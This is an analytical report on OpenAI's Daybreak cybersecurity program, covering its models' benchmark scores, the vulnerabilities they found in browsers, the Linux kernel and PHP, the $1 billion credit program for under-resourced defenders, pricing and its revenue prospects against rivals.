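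GPT-5.6-Cyber's test results in August were mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it from, on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on another internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits, with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with a limit of 600.

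In August, customers with Red access were paying largely for a model that was allowed to carry out advanced requests. The specialist model completed 95% of these requests and the general model completed 2%, but neither was clearly more skilled. That appears to have changed with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks.

Scores from different months are not always comparable. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model, had scored 39.5% in June, so the models appear to have gotten worse over the summer. The likely explanation is that OpenAI moved the test to a new, more secure environment before August, and on the new version GPT-5.6-Cyber did beat its predecessor.

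### Results on real software

Flaws found in widely used software are better evidence of a model's ability than benchmarks, because someone outside OpenAI has to confirm and fix them. OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Google fixed one and gave it the public identifier CVE-2026-15903. The other was still in confidential disclosure in August.

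Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports, according to OpenAI. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that Firefox had been through a similar search in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. The earlier search makes the new result more impressive, and it also means that one strong model can miss dozens of serious flaws that another later finds.

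In the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research set-up in July. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, Shao reports. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first. But the figures don't measure how many flaws have been fixed. The 588 new ones add to the backlog that Daybreak is meant to reduce until the kernel's developers write patches and server owners install them.

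The best figures on repairs come from Patch the Planet. An August version of OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, lists 41 projects, 858 issues and 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. That is 54% of the patches, or about one accepted patch for every six issues. The final rates could be higher, because some issues will have turned out to be false alarms or duplicates and some patches were probably still awaiting review. Acceptance is good evidence that a patch works, since maintainers have no obvious reason to take bad code from OpenAI. However, human experts checked the work before the maintainers saw it, so part of the credit is theirs.

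The totals for Codex Security are far larger and harder to interpret. By June it had scanned more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had automatically marked at least 500,000 more. The human count is more reliable, because the automatic one may include trivial flaws and findings that disappeared when a developer deleted the code for another reason. OpenAI did not disclose how severe the findings were or what share proved false.

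Customers' accounts are positive but few. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort. SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner, and OpenAI chose the quotation. Daniel Alabi, who studies computer engineering at the University of Illinois, thought in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber's benchmark gains mattered less than its apparent usefulness for multi-step work, such as proposing a patch, testing it and trying again (University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026)). He is an informed observer from outside the company, but he did not report testing the model.

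OpenAI's published results establish that the models can find and help fix serious flaws, but not how much a typical customer gains. A controlled trial could measure that gain by giving some security teams Daybreak and others their usual tools, then comparing how many serious flaws each group had repaired after three months and how many hours it had spent. None of the published results makes this comparison.

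### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in December. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

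The researchers used an OpenAI model, but they may not have used Daybreak. They could have worked with a general model on an ordinary account, with Blue or Red access, or through a partner's product. The case is evidence that OpenAI's models help find important flaws, but OpenAI may have earned only the price of ordinary usage from it.

It also shows a limit of the six-step loop. A small number of experts found the flaws and wrote the patches, but the danger lasted until the owners of a vast number of servers had installed the new version. Codex Security can propose a patch for code that its customer controls, but it cannot update web servers that other people run.

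## What OpenAI earns and gives away in cybersecurity

The largest sum OpenAI has publicly attached to Daybreak is the $1 billion it plans to give away through a program called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. Its president, Greg Brockman, told 300 security leaders about the program at the company's headquarters on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The program offers subsidized use of Daybreak, along with training and technical help, to organisations that run essential services and have little to spend on security.

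### Who gets the credits

The program gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It started in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks. After earlier attacks on American water systems, the company had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and assistance, a thousandth of the new commitment.

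To apply for credits, an organisation fills in OpenAI's form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, describing what it protects and how Daybreak would help. The form does not guarantee eligibility or funding and gives no timeline. Neither the form nor the announcement states how much one organisation can receive.

Credits are of little use to a water company that has nobody to act on what the models find. Axios notes that such organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. OpenAI is therefore running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings with thousands of American public bodies. A first group of defenders will get guided training in checking the models' findings and coordinating repairs.

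OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. At an even pace, they would have used half by early December. The announcement does not commit OpenAI to publishing how much they use. One passage of it includes training, technical support and partnerships in the $1 billion, but another describes the whole amount as subsidized access.

### What $100 of credits costs OpenAI

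OpenAI charges for its models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In the autumn, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model then behind Daybreak Blue, at $4 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $20 per million output tokens (text it writes).

Suppose a town's water department has $100 of credits and scans the code of its billing website. If the model reads 15 million tokens and writes 2 million (both numbers are invented), the scan costs $60 for reading and $40 for writing, which uses up the credits. The town pays nothing, but OpenAI still has to run the computers. If computing costs OpenAI 40 cents for every dollar of list price, it loses $40 on the scan. The 40 cents is also illustrative, and the true cost could be much higher or lower.

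Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, so it is neither revenue nor $1 billion of spending. Forlini, however, wrote in September that OpenAI would "invest" the sum, and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn*, wrote that it had pledged to "spend" it. If the whole commitment consists of usage at list price, then at the assumed 40 cents on the dollar it would cost OpenAI $400 million, less than 1% of the cash the company expects to burn in 2026. The cost would be lower if the free work ran on machines that would otherwise stand idle, and higher if it displaced paying customers.

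"Subsidized" need not mean free. If the town had to pay $30 of the $100 itself, OpenAI could record that $30 as revenue.

### From free use to a contract

The town could start paying when its credits run out, though if it budgets once a year, it might have to wait for the next budget. Every verified government body can use Daybreak Blue at half price from October 2026 to December 2028, under an agreement with the US government that OpenAI extended to states, towns and tribes, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Daybreak Red, with its specialist models, stays at the standard price.

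Half price leaves OpenAI little room for profit. Suppose the town runs one $100 scan a month, free for the first six months, and each scan costs OpenAI $40 in computing. The free scans cost OpenAI $240. The town then pays $50 a month, which leaves OpenAI $10 after computing costs. OpenAI would need 24 months to recover the $240, but only 22 months of the discount agreement remain after February 2027. A community bank that paid the full $100 after the same free scans would cover that cost in four months.

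Recipients who used up $1 billion in six months would be using $2 billion a year at list price. If a quarter of that use continued at half price, OpenAI would earn $250 million a year. A quarter may be optimistic, because OpenAI chose these organisations for their lack of money.

Recipients may also struggle to use the credits in time. The $1 billion would pay for 10 million scans like the town's. To use it all, even 20,000 organisations would each have to run 500 scans in six months, or about 19 a week. A small water utility probably buys most of its software and has little code of its own to scan. Large recipients, such as state governments and open-source projects, could use far more credits, and the specialist models consume them faster.

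### What paying customers are charged

The same invented scan, with 15 million tokens of input and 2 million of output, would have cost these amounts in the autumn:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (general model) | $2 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Daybreak Blue) | $4 | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (general model) | $10 | $50 | $250 |
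| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | $12.50 | $75 | $337.50 |
| GPT-6 Cyber (Daybreak Red) | $20 | $100 | $500 |

The GPT-6 Cyber price comes from *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, and the other prices come from OpenAI. OpenAI called its GPT-5.6 Sol pricing promotional and promised to keep it until at least 21 November. Running an agent that reads the same code repeatedly also costs less, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for text it has recently stored.

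GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra but offers only modest extra ability. On the exploit-building test ExploitGym, a version of Astra that refused fewer requests scored 42.4%, against 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, according to the *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* post. Astra solved more problems than GPT-6 Cyber on FrontierCyber, a test by the security firm Irregular. Customers who mostly review code may see little reason to pay double, but those who need advanced exploits may find that no other OpenAI model will build them.

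Prices for general models are falling quickly. When Daybreak launched in May, the standard GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, according to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. The town's scan would have cost $135 at those prices and $50 with GPT-6 Sol in the autumn, so customers would have to run 2.7 times as many scans for OpenAI to earn the same amount.

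OpenAI made Codex Security's command-line tool open source in July but still controls access to the scanner, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*. Developers can build the tool into their work for free, and OpenAI can charge for the scanning.

### No published revenue

Neither OpenAI nor the press appears to have published a revenue figure or a run rate for Daybreak. OpenAI has also been vague about who pays. In September it said thousands of defenders used Daybreak at 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces", including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. An approved organisation does not necessarily pay, and one company may have several workspaces.

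Forrester lists nine financial companies that OpenAI names as reference customers, including JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. They use some OpenAI product, but not necessarily Daybreak. Several are also Anthropic reference customers.

Daybreak's sales are probably included in the larger categories that OpenAI discusses. According to *Introducing Aardvark*, OpenAI released Codex Security in March to existing subscribers to ChatGPT's Enterprise, Business and Edu plans, with the first month free. OpenAI's billing guide puts Codex under the same credit system as ChatGPT's other business features, so a company may pay for a security scan from the same balance as its ordinary programming work. That money would count as enterprise revenue. When a security company calls a GPT Cyber model from its own software, the payment would normally count as API revenue. If Daybreak's sales are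 recorded this way, the doubling of OpenAI's enterprise run rate in the third quarter already includes some of them, and adding a separate estimate for cybersecurity would count those sales twice.

Resale makes the accounting even harder. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber at $13.75 and $82.50 per million tokens, exactly 10% above OpenAI's standard price. OpenAI also adds 10% when customers want their data processed in a particular region, so AWS customers probably pay no extra margin. The two companies must split the price, but the price lists do not show how, and OpenAI may record only its share.

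OpenAI's partners can build the models into their products or use them in services, where the partners' own staff do the work and deliver the results to customers. By September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI's partner page doesn't list resale prices.

Forrester expected a Fortune 500 company to budget $250,000 to more than $2 million per major codebase for Daybreak in fiscal 2027. If each of the 2,000 approved organisations spent $250,000 a year, OpenAI would take in $500 million. But many of them are surely smaller than a Fortune 500 company, and some use the models for free. A few security firms that resell the models to thousands of customers could spend far more.

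Forrester's forecast, made before OpenAI published prices for the Cyber models, looks high for routine scanning. Running the hypothetical scan every week would cost $5,200 a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and $26,000 with GPT-6 Cyber. A company would need much larger scans, or many more of them, to reach $250,000. A big company could spend that much, because several agents may each read the same code, and Forrester warns that this kind of work uses a lot of tokens.

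### Why companies may buy

Gartner, a research firm, forecast in September that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, almost double the $25.9 billion of 2025, Shao reported. A 1 percent share would be $513 million. Most of the money will go to companies other than OpenAI, because security budgets cover far more than the use of a model, but the market is growing fast enough to have room for a new supplier.

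Dali Rajic, who became OpenAI's chief revenue officer in August, comes from the cybersecurity software industry and now leads the effort to sell Daybreak to large companies.

Fear of attackers with AI drives much of the demand. More than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, warned in an open letter on 27 August of a "narrowing window" before such attacks put critical public services at severe risk, according to Coker. Many of the signatories sell defences, so the letter is weak evidence of how close the danger is. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October, is better evidence. It estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. By that estimate, anyone could download a model in mid-October that was about as good at cybersecurity as the best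 closed models of March or April, before Daybreak existed.

Attackers can run such a model without a vendor watching them. A defender with a better model can find and fix many of the same flaws first, but has to keep upgrading to stay ahead. That need for upgrades suits OpenAI, which has been releasing a new Cyber model every two or three months.

The short lead also limits what OpenAI can charge. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, they will match GPT-6 Cyber in May or June 2027, though that gap is an estimate for the field as a whole, and the lag behind any one specialist model could be longer. The free credits should run out in March, so some recipients will be deciding whether to pay OpenAI only two or three months before they could get similar ability elsewhere. A water utility is unlikely to run its own model, but a security company could run one for it and charge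 less than OpenAI. OpenAI will probably find it easier to sell each new model to customers who need the best than to keep charging high prices for older ones.

### Rivals, partners and the limits on access

Anthropic's and Google's models are also ahead of the downloadable ones, and both companies want the same customers as OpenAI. Anthropic's program for vetted users is called Glasswing, and its Claude Security product competes with Codex Security. Google used to emphasise a cheap, lightweight model for scanning large codebases repeatedly. According to Shao, it now also has a program called Fairwind, which offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cybersecurity guardrails.

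The competition already shows in prices. Forrester reports that in May Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. At those rates, the hypothetical scan would cost $625. When GPT-6 Cyber launched six months later, the same scan cost $500. Forrester sees no clear winner among the leading models and advises security chiefs to use several. It cites Mozilla, whose system for testing Firefox can swap one model for another. If customers can switch that easily, OpenAI has to compete for them again with every release.

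Established security firms both help and limit OpenAI's cybersecurity business. CrowdStrike, Snyk and others on OpenAI's partner list already have the customers, and their products record which flaws a company has and who should fix them. Forrester expects customers' contracts with these firms, worth $200,000 to more than $1 million a year at a large company, to continue alongside Daybreak for the foreseeable future. OpenAI can reach thousands of organisations through its partners that it could not visit itself, but the partners own the customer relationships and can replace OpenAI's model with another.

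OpenAI has a better chance of taking business from firms that do penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Forrester puts the price of a test at $50,000 to $150,000 and expects disruption there sooner. For $50,000, a customer could run the hypothetical scan 100 times with GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak Red Team already does this sort of work on web applications. Human testers also choose targets, talk to staff and take responsibility for the report, so customers would still pay them part of their current fee.

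Buyers also have practical objections. Security departments usually pay per device or per developer, so their annual bill is easy to predict, but a scan with several agents can use far more tokens than expected. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims For The Agentic AppSec Workflow* adds that Daybreak's work ends with the patch, so customers need other products to watch running systems and respond to break-ins. It also objects that OpenAI decides which customers may use which abilities and gives them limited insight into how it applies its access rules. OpenAI could also withdraw a Red model after a company has built its security around it.

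Vetting slows sales even to customers who accept these terms, and those who want GPT-6 Cyber need another approval in addition to Red access. Large customers often want help with installation too. Soon after Daybreak's launch, Forrester counted about 150 engineers at the OpenAI subsidiary that does this work, and called the shortage of these engineers the main constraint on adoption. OpenAI can ease the shortage by hiring more of them and passing work to consultancies such as Accenture, but it can't as easily relax the vetting for a model it rates Critical.
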